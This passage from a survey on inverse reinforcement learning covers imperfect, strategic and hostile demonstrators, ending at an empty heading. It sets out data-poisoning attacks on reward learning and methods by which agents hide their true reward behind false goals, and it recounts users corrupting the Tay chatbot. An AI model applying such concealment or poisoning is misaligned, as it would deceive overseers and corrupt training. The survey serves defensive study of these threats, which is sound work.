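D-REX has no human ranker to mislead it, but it assumes that the demonstrators are better than random and that more noise makes performance worse. A demonstrator who always takes the short cliff route because of the fence violates both assumptions. Their true return is −14, while choosing between the two original routes at random would average −12. D-REX still ranks the noiseless runs highest, so it infers that the cliff route is better.

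In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (2023), Huo, Wang and Xu objected that D-REX ignores how far apart two noise levels are. D-REX ranks a run with 25% random actions above runs with 50% and 100%, but treats the two comparisons the same. Their method weights each comparison by the difference in noise, and they report better results than D-REX on Atari games and simulated robots.

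### Learning from failures

Unlike a ranking, which only compares attempts, a failure label marks an attempt as one that shouldn't be imitated at all. Labelled failures can provide information that successes lack. Competent drivers never drive across the pavement, so recordings of them can't show whether it is forbidden or merely out of the way. A recording of someone who drove across it and failed the driving test is evidence that it is forbidden.

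Brown and colleagues describe two early methods of this kind. In 2011, Grollman and Billard used attempts by people who couldn't complete a task, after sorting them by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson extended maximum entropy IRL so that the learner matches the feature counts of successful demonstrations and avoids matching those of failed ones.

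The second method needs labels showing which attempts failed and a list of the features the reward may depend on, but the labels don't give the cause of a failure. If someone takes the long route and runs out of battery, the failure label counts as evidence against the inland cells, even though they had nothing to do with the battery.

### Estimating skill and reward together

All the approaches so far depend on somebody's judgement of quality, or on an assumption that replaces it. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, called IRLEED, only has to know who made each recording. Each demonstrator has a beta and a personal error in the reward weights, and the learner estimates these along with the weights that everyone shares. The shared weights change in the direction

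sum over people of beta × (that person's feature counts − the model's counts for that person)

so careful people have more influence. Each beta rises when the demonstrator earns more than the model under the reward that the learner attributes to that person, and falls when the model earns more.

In grid-world tests with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies earned about 30% more reward on average than those from pooled maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators consistently acted on rewards with large errors. On a lunar-landing task with the worst mix of demonstrators, IRLEED earned 1.28 times as much reward as the best demonstrator, while the same algorithm without the skill estimates earned 0.68 times as much as that demonstrator. But on Hopper, learning from an expert's run mixed with two worse ones still worked less well than learning from the expert's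 run alone.

IRLEED isn't guaranteed to find the true reward, partly because it still can't separate beta from the size of the reward. On the cliff grid, betas of 1 and 0.25 with a penalty of 2 fit the two people's behavior exactly as well as betas of 4 and 1 with a penalty of 1.25. Recording more people on the same grid doesn't help, because each new person adds another unknown beta.

The personal errors create a further ambiguity, since the learner could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behavior by their personal errors. IRLEED discourages this by penalizing the squares of the errors. In the simplest case, this places the shared reward at the average of what the demonstrators believe. That is sensible if their errors cancel out, as they tended to in the grid-world tests, where the errors were random with an average of zero. But if nine people in ten believe in the fence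 and act as though the penalty were 0.45, while the tenth knows that it is 2, the shared penalty comes out at about 0.6 and the tenth person appears to have the largest error.

### Separating the task from personal style

People who are equally good at a task may do it differently, and Xue and colleagues found that this difference alone can make an inferred reward less accurate. On Hopper, an earlier method for suboptimal data inferred rewards that had correlations of 0.93 and 0.92 with the true reward when it learned from two styles separately, but only 0.58 when it learned from both together.

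Their own method, REPRESENT, divides the reward for each style into a part shared by all styles and a style-specific part. It first infers a rough reward for each style and trains a policy on it. It then adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy and fits a smooth curve to the decline in performance. Finally, it trains the shared and style-specific parts to reproduce these curves. One term in the training objective keeps the style-specific parts small, so that the shared part explains as much as possible, and another makes the styles distinguishable.

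The shared part had a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward on Hopper and 0.93 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A policy trained on it earned 1,692 on Hopper, compared with 1,393 for the average demonstration. With both styles pooled, D-REX earned less than 1. The only human demonstrations came from experimenters who used a keyboard to move a kettle with a simulated robot arm. In that task, the shared reward produced better policies than either set of demonstrations, but the rewards for the individual styles hardly helped.

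REPRESENT requires a style label for each recording, and most of the tests involved only two styles. Wrong labels would mix the styles again, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. Correct labels don't protect it from a fault that all the styles share, such as walking along the cliff, which one group might do quickly and another slowly.

### Using identity as a clue to quality

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, introduced LEOS-IL, which needs each demonstrator's identity and the answers to a few questions. The method treats every demonstrator as a mixture of the same two policies, one good and one bad. Suppose Ann and Bob supply equal amounts of data, and the good policy produces 90% of Ann's moves and 10% of Bob's. Then 90% of the moves that only the good policy makes come from Ann, and 90% of the moves that only the bad policy makes come from Bob.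 A classifier that learns to guess who made each move therefore learns indirectly which moves are good.

The learner doesn't know the 90% and 10% figures, so it starts with random guesses. It trains the classifier using those guesses, counts how many of each person's moves now look good, and repeats with the new figures. If everyone's estimated skill ends up nearly the same, the learner starts again from different guesses.

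Knowing who gave each demonstration isn't enough to tell which of the two policies is the good one, because calling Ann the bad demonstrator and Bob the good one fits the data just as well as the reverse. An expert therefore checks five moves, and the method reverses all the labels if most of the expert's answers disagree with them. In a separate test, checking one move worked about as well as checking five. The learner then trains with the resulting scores as its reward, while using its own attempts to refine them.

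Pan and colleagues tested this with six simulated demonstrators on each of four robots. When 10% to 90% of a demonstrator's moves were good, LEOS-IL earned at least twice as much reward as any competing method that used the same data. On three of the robots, it did slightly better than GAIL trained only on the good moves. When all the demonstrators were poor, with 5% to 15% good moves, the first stage separated them poorly. Only 43% to 79% of the moves it labelled good were actually good, depending on the robot. The second stage raised this to between 88% and nearly 100%, and the final policies still outperformed the competing methods.

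The tests favoured the method in two ways. Pan and colleagues made each data set by mixing moves from one good policy and one bad one, exactly as the method assumes. They also set the share of moves that the second stage treats as good to the true average, which in effect gave the learner delta. Real people make different kinds of mistakes. If Ann errs by walking along the cliff and Bob by going too far inland, the classifier can tell them apart by their mistakes and may treat this difference in style as one in skill.

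### Stated limits on suboptimality

A designer who cannot score moves or rank attempts may still know that a trainee driver is never more than ten seconds a lap slower than the best possible time. This limit can narrow down the possible rewards without any assumption about how the trainee makes mistakes. The learner keeps every reward under which the trainee's shortfall stays within the limit, and these rewards form the feasible reward set.

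Poiani and colleagues studied the case of one optimal expert and several worse ones with known limits. On the original cliff grid, an expert who always takes the long route shows that the edge penalty is at least 1. Suppose a second person always takes the short route, and the designer knows that this person loses at most 4 units of reward. Then

(6 + 4 × penalty) − 10 ≤ 4

so the penalty is at most 2. The expert alone leaves every value above 1 possible, and the worse demonstrator supplies the upper bound.

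The second demonstrator narrows the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations by acting differently from the expert while losing only a limited amount. A demonstrator who copies the expert adds nothing, and neither does one whose limit is so large that no reward could violate it. But Poiani and colleagues show that estimating the smaller set from samples is statistically harder than estimating the set for a single expert.

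Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed the expert. Their method looks for a reward r together with a value V for every state, such that for every state s and action a

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + discount × average V of the next state

Any V that satisfies this is at least as high as the best return obtainable from each state. Each demonstrator then adds one more condition:

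(1 − discount) × average V at the start − demonstrator's average reward per step ≤ demonstrator's limit

where the average reward per step gives later steps less weight, in line with the discount. The left-hand side is at least as large as the demonstrator's true shortfall, and equals it when V is as low as the first condition allows. The unknown quantities r and V are multiplied only by known numbers, so all the conditions are linear and a standard solver can handle them.

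Adding a demonstrator adds a condition, so the feasible set can shrink or stay the same but never grow. As long as the limits are true, it never loses the true reward either. Kim and colleagues prove that the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below

share of time spent on new state-action pairs / number of pairs already seen

when the rewards of all the pairs add up to 1. For someone who spends 20% of the time on new pairs after others have covered 50, this means a limit below 0.004. That is strict, but the reward of a typical pair is also tiny on this scale, and the set can shrink under looser limits too.

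### Recovering the best behaviour when nobody shows it

Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the feasible set comes to the set of rewards under which the optimal policy is best. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. The second allows every demonstrator to be poor, but requires, roughly, that whenever the optimal policy does badly under a reward, at least one demonstrator does worse under that reward than their limit allows.

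The cliff grid with the 14-step inland route meets this requirement. One person always takes the short route and another always takes the inland route, and both routes are worth −14. Nobody takes the 10-step route, which is worth −10. The designer correctly states that each person loses at most 4 units, and the step cost is 1. If the edge penalty were 0.5, the short route would be worth −8 and the person who goes inland would lose 6, which exceeds the limit. Any penalty below 1 would also put that person over the limit, and any penalty above 2 would do the same for the person who takes the short route. For every penalty that remains, the 10-step route is at least as good as the other two.

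Given equal numbers of recordings from the same two people, maximum entropy IRL infers a penalty of 0.995, which makes the short route the best by a small margin.

A robot needs a single reward, but the feasible set contains many, always including useless ones that give all behaviour the same score. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline policy. This rule is less convincing than the feasible set. On this grid, with a baseline that picks routes at random, the rule selects a penalty of exactly 1, at which the short route ties with the 10-step one.

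The rule worked much better in their experiments, which used 20-by-20 grids with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one test, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, so adding demonstrators widened the coverage without raising anyone's skill. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short of the best return under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. When each new demonstrator knew all the earlier shortcuts plus one more, the shortfall dropped from 0.428 to 0.002 with their method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL. They gave every demonstrator the same limit of 0.1, which suggests the method can work with fairly crude limits.

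The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require a chain of calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained a scoring model on the demonstrations and measured how often it scored a correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. The rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because it gave higher scores to the dummy calls that filled the data. The experiment didn't train a model to produce better answers.

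### When the limits are wrong

A limit that is too generous does little harm except that it leaves bad rewards in the set. If the designer allows both people on the three-route grid to lose 8 units, every penalty from 0 to 3 remains possible, including those that make the cliff the best route.

A limit that is too strict can exclude the true penalty, and the learner can only sometimes detect this. If the designer says that the person who goes inland loses at most 3 units, no penalty satisfies all the conditions, because that person loses 4 compared with the 10-step route whatever the penalty is. But if the designer says that the person on the short route loses at most 2, the learner finds a range of penalties from 1 to 1.5, and nothing indicates a mistake. That range excludes the true penalty of 2, and with any penalty in it, a robot goes along the cliff on the second grid.

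When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the learner performs and whether it can still satisfy the conditions. The performance check needs an independent measure of success, which a designer trying to infer the reward may not have. The designer could instead ask the demonstrators how good they are, but anyone with a stake in what the robot learns has a reason to exaggerate.

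## The view that some demonstrators pursue their own ends

A demonstrator who exaggerates may be skilled, well informed and perfectly rational. If a robot will repeat what it learns a thousand times, one slightly worse demonstration is a small sacrifice for a thousand runs that suit the demonstrator better. Inference then becomes a game, because the best demonstration depends on how the learner will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how people choose their demonstrations. A designer whose model perfectly fits people's behaviour when they don't know about the robot can still infer the wrong reward from the same people once they know.

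Some demonstrators who know that a learner is watching may use this knowledge to help it, sway it or hide information from it. Others don't care that it is watching, because they only want to finish and get paid.

### Demonstrating in order to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as the human acts. It should help the human get what they want rather than want the same thing for itself. If it learns that someone wants coffee, for example, it should help them get coffee. Because the two share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns.

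In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and the values of one paperclip and one staple add up to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes the person is an expert, and that starts by treating all values as equally likely, can conclude only that a paperclip is worth less than 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers a value of 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

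Under the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At either limit, 92 items of one kind are worth exactly as much as 51 of each. An expert would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes the person is an expert therefore infers slightly wrong values for most people in this range, though here the error doesn't change what the robot makes.

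Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a teacher for a robot that uses maximum entropy IRL. The teacher picks the path with the highest value of

return of the path − weight × (distance from the target feature counts)²

where the target is what the robot would expect to see under the true reward. In one grid with two good areas, an expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other. The teacher visits both. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot lost less reward after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. This teacher knew exactly which algorithm the robot used, which few real teachers do.

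*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games and dropped the requirement that the human be fully rational. In the solutions computed in the paper, the human still teaches, and the robot earns more reward by interpreting the human's behaviour as teaching.

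### Misjudging whether people are teaching

A robot that expects teaching can draw conclusions that are too strong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, a literal person, who acts only for the reward, is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects a teacher would therefore wrongly conclude that grass is forbidden if it saw a literal person use the pavement.

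Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes the person is a teacher, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that assumes it is watching a teacher can therefore wrongly infer a ban from a literal person's behavior.

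Milli and Dragan prove that, when human and robot share a payoff, it is safer for the robot to take people literally, because taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. The proof has three steps. Teachers do best with a robot that expects teaching, since that robot is the best response to them. With a literal robot, teachers do at least as well as literal people, because they choose their demonstrations to improve on literal ones. Literal people do at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching.

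The second step of the proof assumes that the teacher actually helps the literal robot. This assumption fails for the teacher who went far inland on half the trips to stress the danger of the cliff, because maximum entropy IRL then inferred that steps carried no penalty. The proof therefore doesn't cover demonstrations that are meant to help but mislead the learner.

Milli and Dragan also had data from sixty workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, and they earned two cents per point. Some acted only for themselves, while others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. Those who knew about the learner more often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

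The robot's task was to identify the correct reward function out of eight. The robot that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the proof predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90% and barely affected the literal robot. That explains only part of the result, because at 90% the robot that expected teaching would still have been more accurate than the literal robot.

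A mixture of the two models predicted the participants' actions far better than either model alone, but using it didn't improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan show that one model can predict behaviour from a known reward better than another, yet be worse at inferring the reward from behaviour. A designer who chooses a behavioural model for its predictive accuracy may therefore choose one that is worse at inferring rewards.

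### Exaggerating to gain influence

When several people share a robot, each may want it to do something different. Suppose two people demonstrate how often to use a route, and the robot copies the average. One wants the robot never to use it and demonstrates 0%. The other wants the robot to use it 30% of the time. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot uses the route 15% of the time. But the second person can get the 30% they want by demonstrating 60%.

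If this is the short route on the cliff grid and the step cost is 1, maximum entropy IRL infers an edge penalty of 1.43 from the honest demonstrations and 1.21 from the exaggerated ones. It would also infer 1.21 if the second person had demonstrated honestly and the first had not taken part.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give the general rule for a learner that matches average feature counts:

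what to demonstrate = number of people × what you want − sum of what the others demonstrate

Here that is 2 × 30 − 0 = 60. When no single path has the required feature counts, the person looks for the path that comes closest. A computer can find this path quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection.

A larger group helps more. If the other nine people in a group of ten demonstrate 0%, the same person would need to demonstrate 300% to bring the average to 30%. Demonstrating 100% would bring it only to 10%, although that is still more than the 3% an honest demonstration would produce.

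An earlier paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), tested the incentive on a small simulated grid with three features. One demonstrator cared about two of them. This demonstrator did best by being honest when the other person cared only about one of those two. When the other person cared only about the third, the demonstrator's best demonstration departed from their ideal path and changed the reward that maximum entropy IRL inferred.

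Replacing the average with a more sophisticated rule doesn't remove the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a voting theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If everyone has a best demonstration that doesn't depend on what the others do, and the learner makes no random choices, then either the learner can reach only two outcomes or one person determines the outcome. The theorem applies when people care little about what happens to them during the demonstration.

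### When honest demonstration pays

Demonstrations often have consequences of their own. A commuter who drives a bad route to influence a navigation system still arrives late. Fickinger and colleagues write the demonstrator's aim as

weight × return from the demonstration + return from the robot's behaviour

where the weight says how much the demonstration matters compared with what the robot does later. Suppose the person who wants 30% minds any departure from it in proportion to the square of the gap, both in their own trips and in the robot's. With a weight of 0, they demonstrate 60%. With a weight of 1 they demonstrate 36%, and with a weight of 10 about 30.7%. The exaggeration shrinks but never quite disappears, because the last small departure from honesty costs almost nothing.

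Honesty becomes the best choice outright if even the smallest lie has a definite cost. Fickinger and colleagues prove that it pays under any learning rule once the weight exceeds

largest possible reward / smallest gap between the best reward and a lesser one

because a lie then costs more than it could ever gain. For a long task, the "largest possible reward" has to cover everything the robot might earn along its path, so the required weight can be very high. In their simulated grid, the strategic demonstrator became honest only at weights above about 100. A real robot may act thousands of times after a handful of demonstrations, which pushes the weight towards zero.

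Smaller weights still help. Suppose three people vote on three options, which one voter values at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for the second and third options, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average. Switching to the second option is worth 0.4. But if each voter must also live with their chosen option once, the switch loses 0.1 and is no longer worthwhile. This requirement reduces the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie from a third to a ninth.

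Even honest demonstrations may not reveal the best compromise. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that rewards each person for an option only the first time they choose it, so that people choose options in order of preference and reveal their full rankings.

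This work's evidence from real people is an anecdote about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. Within a day, pranksters had sent it so many extreme messages that it learned to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender. That is plausible but untested, and some of the pranksters may simply have wanted Tay to fail.

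### Hiding the reward

An adaptive radar reveals its priorities through how it adjusts its signals to each target, and a hostile aircraft that infers those priorities can jam the radar more effectively. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose actions that defeat this inference.

The observer in their work uses a method from economics. If a shopper buys tea when coffee was no dearer, the shopper must like tea at least as much. Afriat's theorem extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. The choices are consistent with maximising some utility (the economists' counterpart of a reward function) exactly when one can find a value for each choice and a positive scale for each occasion such that, for every pair of choices A and B,

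value of B ≤ value of A + scale at A × (cost of B − cost of A, both at A's prices)

The aircraft's manoeuvres correspond to prices, and the radar's settings correspond to purchases. Usually, many utilities satisfy all the inequalities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that analysts who want a single utility can choose one near the centre of the set of those that do.

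The radar exploits this by changing its settings just enough to move its true utility to the edge of the set. An observer who picks a utility from the middle of the set then gets the wrong one. The designer chooses how far to move it, from no concealment to the point where the true utility fails the inequalities. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer already knows the utility and is trying to infer the radar's resource limit, so the radar hides the limit by deliberately exceeding it a little. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) covers both cases and shows in simulation that the radar's performance always falls as it conceals more.

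*Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) reports how much performance a radar loses by concealing its aims when the observer's measurements are noisy. The observer uses a statistical test to judge whether the radar is maximising anything. The test should wrongly reject an ordinary radar at most 5% of the time. The table shows the results over 20 simulated exchanges as the radar put more weight on concealment.

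| Weight on concealment | Chance that the observer is fooled | Radar's loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 |

A fooled observer concludes that the radar has no utility to infer. The losses don't rise steadily, probably because the radar chooses its settings with a random search, which can stop at a local optimum. With the observer's test set at 10%, the radar could fool the observer every time, but at a loss of 0.3.

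These results favour the radar, because it knows which test the observer uses and the observer doesn't suspect deception. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of a suspicious observer to future work. An observer who expected concealment could stop trusting the centre of the set.

### Randomness and false goals

Forest rangers who patrol where animals gather may lead poachers to them. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prove that making the patrols as random as possible, while keeping the average reward above some minimum, fails as a defence against the causal version of maximum entropy IRL. The method assumes that demonstrators follow exactly this kind of policy, except that every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. An observer who knows the policy therefore recovers a reward that ranks all possible policies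 correctly, unless the rangers act completely at random.

Suppose three sites are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the rangers need an average of 2.2 per visit. They can achieve this most randomly by visiting the sites on about 44%, 32% and 24% of patrols, respectively. A poacher who counts the patrols to each site will rank the sites correctly by value.

The rangers can reach the same average by visiting the best site on 60% of patrols, the worst on 40% and the middle one never. An observer now infers that the middle site is worth least. Chirra and colleagues automate this kind of deception with an "anti-reward", a false goal that draws the agent away from its best paths. The agent pursues the anti-reward as far as it can while earning the required minimum of true reward.

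The tests used simulated environments, including a grid of four rooms and a frozen lake. When an observer watched ten runs of the most random policy, a policy trained on the inferred reward earned almost as much as the optimal policy, even when the agent had sacrificed much of its own reward. The anti-reward hid the true reward far better, with correlations between the inferred and true rewards of 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05 in three environments, even though the observer had full knowledge of the agent's policy. An existing method that adds noise during training did nearly as well, at 0.31, 0.09 and 0.11. A different way of building the anti-reward did worse than both, at 0.67, 0.22 and 0.34, so how well the true reward is hidden depends heavily on the choice of false goal.

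Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who knew about the deception. These observers grouped the places the agent visited into clusters and inferred a reward from one cluster, chosen either at random or because the agent spent the most time there. Both methods did worse than ordinary IRL. But these are simple countermeasures, and in the three-site example a poacher who just went to the most visited site would find the most animals.

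*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) considers an observer who sees a single run and has a list of possible rewards to choose from. Chirra and colleagues warn that methods designed for one run can reveal the reward over many. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) separates privacy, which leaves an observer uncertain, from deception, which makes the observer believe something false. An uncertain learner can gather more data or refrain from acting on the inferred reward, but a deceived one has no reason to do either.

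### Saving effort

An operator paid per recording earns the same whatever the robot infers. Crowdsourcing researchers often model careless workers as "spammers", whose answers are unrelated to the correct ones, and look for them by checking how much each worker agrees with the others. This approach suits workers who click at random, like the demonstrator who chose a route past the cliff by coin toss.

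A worker who wants to finish quickly departs from the true reward more systematically. Suppose the time and boredom of each step add a penalty of 2 to the true reward for the worker. The short route is now worth −26 to the worker and the long one −30, so the worker takes the short route on 98% of trips. With the step penalty fixed at 1, the learner infers an edge penalty of exactly 0, as though the cliff were harmless. Checking whether such workers agree with one another doesn't expose them either, because the same route is quickest for all of them.

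Giving demonstrations real consequences for the demonstrator is a remedy for exaggeration, but it makes this problem worse because it encourages people to act on their own reward, which for a tired worker includes getting home early.

Pay can bring the two rewards closer together, as it did for the Mechanical Turk workers who earned two cents per point. On the cliff grid, a bonus worth 2 units to the worker for every unit of true return would add 8 units to the advantage of the long route. The worker would then take the short route on only 1.8% of trips, and the learner would infer the correct penalty of 2. But the designer would already need to know the true reward to calculate that bonus. Paying for something easy to check, such as whether the cup is still on the shelf a minute later, is more practical, but it gives the worker a reason to do only enough to pass the check.

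## The view that some demonstrators are attackers

A saboteur wants the robot to learn badly, unlike a worker who does just enough to pass a check and doesn't care how well it learns. Methods built for honest error assume that errors scatter and that harmful ones are rare, but a saboteur chooses errors for the harm they do, and they all push the same way. Estimating skill may not help, because a saboteur can be very skilled and behave perfectly except where it matters. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, object that the robust Bayesian method of Zheng and colleagues copes with at most 10% random noise and can't handle structured adversarial behaviour.

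Maximum entropy IRL gives a saboteur extra influence because it treats each mistake that loses a lot of reward as strong evidence about what the reward is. A saboteur can deliberately make such mistakes much more often than a careful person would by accident.

An attacker can easily find somewhere to contribute demonstrations. LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, pools recordings that people make in laboratories and homes. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, report that its community collection has 481 data sets and about 22,900 recordings, and point out that nobody guarantees the contributors' integrity. Amusement can be motive enough, as it apparently was for the pranksters who taught Tay to make racist remarks. A commercial supplier could also be hostile. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a company whose recordings look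 safe and would train a safe robot if the buyer used them directly. They do harm only when the buyer uses them to generate additional synthetic demonstrations.

### An attacker who stays close to the expert

Alipanah asks how much damage a demonstrator can do while still resembling an expert. The attacker knows the true reward weights w, the environment's transition probabilities and the expert's behaviour, and solves this problem:

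minimise w · attacker's feature counts

subject to: distance between the attacker's and the expert's feature counts ≤ epsilon

The distance is the Euclidean distance between feature counts. Alipanah chose it partly because it favours many small changes over a few large ones, and small changes are harder to notice. The attacker's policy also has to be possible in the environment. Expected feature counts depend linearly on how often a policy takes each action in each state, so the problem is convex and a standard solver finds the worst policy within the limit.

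The cliff grid with three routes is small enough to solve by hand. The expert always takes the 10-step route, which crosses no edge cells and has a return of −10. With epsilon set to 1, an attacker who deviates only by taking the short route can do so on at most 18% of trips, which lowers the average return per trip by 0.7. An attacker who deviates only by going inland can do so on at most 25% of trips, which lowers the average return by 1.

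Combining the two routes is much worse. The short route saves four steps and the inland route adds four, so their effects on the step count partly cancel out. The attacker can now take the short route on 22% of trips and the inland route on 34%. This mix averages 10.45 steps and 0.89 edge cells, which is 1 unit from the expert's counts, and the return falls to −12.24.

The example also shows a weakness in the formulation. Because the limit applies to averages, this attacker can stay within it while leaving the expert's route on 56% of trips, which anyone watching the trips one at a time would notice.

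### How much a hidden attacker can cost

Alipanah's theorem concerns a learner that reproduces the feature counts of the mixed data, so its return mixes the expert's and the attacker's in the same proportions. Comparing that return with the expert's gives what the attack costs:

loss = delta × (expert's return − attacker's return)

The attacker can't change the expert's return, and delta, the attacker's share of the data, only scales the result. The most harmful demonstrations are therefore the same whether that share is 1% or 50%.

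One more step puts a ceiling on the harm. The gap in returns equals w · (expert's counts − attacker's counts), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such a product can't exceed the lengths of the two lists multiplied together. The second length is at most epsilon, so

loss ≤ delta × epsilon × length of w

On the cliff grid, w is (−1, −2) and its length is √5, or 2.24. With a tenth of the data malicious and epsilon at 1, the learner can lose at most 0.22 points per trip, which is small for a trip worth −10. The attacker who mixes the short and inland routes reaches that limit exactly. Even if every demonstration were malicious, the learner would lose at most 2.24 points per trip.

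The ceiling depends on the product of delta and epsilon, so one contributor in a hundred who strays 10 units from the expert gives the same ceiling as ten in a hundred who stray 1 unit. Halving the deviation a designer tolerates therefore helps as much as halving the share of data from strangers.

The ceiling is less reassuring when a feature carries a large penalty. Suppose the features are steps and falls, and each fall subtracts 100 points from the return. With epsilon at 0.1, an attacker can fall on an extra 10% of trips. If a tenth of the data is malicious, the learner falls on an extra 1% of trips and loses an average of about 1 point per trip. This barely changes the average return, but one extra fall per hundred trips could wreck a robot or injure someone.

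The ceiling also doesn't apply when the learner uses the reward in a different environment. On the second cliff grid, having a tenth of the demonstrations be bad was enough to send the learner along the edge.

### The experiments in CliffWorld and Four Rooms

Alipanah tested the attack in two simulated grid worlds. In CliffWorld, each episode lasts ten steps. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a cliff cell, and −1 for each step. Four Rooms is larger, with narrow passages between the rooms and episodes of 50 steps. Its rewards are 1 for the goal, −3 for a hazardous cell, and −1 for each step.

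Each data set contained 1,000 demonstrations. The expert was soft-rational, as maximum entropy IRL assumes, so the attack was the only flaw in the data. Alipanah replaced a share delta of the expert's demonstrations with either malicious ones or ones from a random policy that had to stay within the same epsilon. The random demonstrations help separate the effect of hostility from that of deviation alone. Alipanah then used maximum entropy IRL to infer a reward, trained a new policy on that reward, and scored the policy by its true return. The results are averages over 30 runs in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms.

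In CliffWorld, 10% malicious data did about as much damage as 50% random data. Errors in the malicious demonstrations tended to cluster near the cliff, although nothing in the formulation required this. As epsilon grew, the damage from malicious demonstrations kept increasing, while the damage from random ones levelled off because random behaviour doesn't effectively exploit the extra freedom to do harm.

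In Four Rooms, the malicious data again did more damage than the random data, but by a smaller margin, and performance declined less steeply. Alipanah attributes this to the larger world, longer episodes and lighter penalties. The effect of lighter penalties also follows from the ceiling, since they make w shorter. At the loosest limits tested, 10% malicious data still lowered performance by roughly 8 points in Four Rooms, compared with 10 in CliffWorld, although it took a limit three times as loose to do this in Four Rooms.

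Those loose limits deserve some suspicion. If every cell of CliffWorld counts as one feature, two policies that each take ten steps can differ by at most about 14 units, and only if each spends the whole episode in a single cell. A limit of 10 therefore does little to make the attacker resemble the expert. At a limit of 0.5, the attacker has to behave like the expert, and the average return stayed above 6 even when all 1,000 demonstrations were malicious, compared with about 16 for expert data alone. At a limit of 10, it fell to about −80, so the policy spent most of its ten steps in the cliff. The poster *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) also concludes that close mimicry of the expert limits the harm even when malicious data are plentiful.

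### What the experiments leave open

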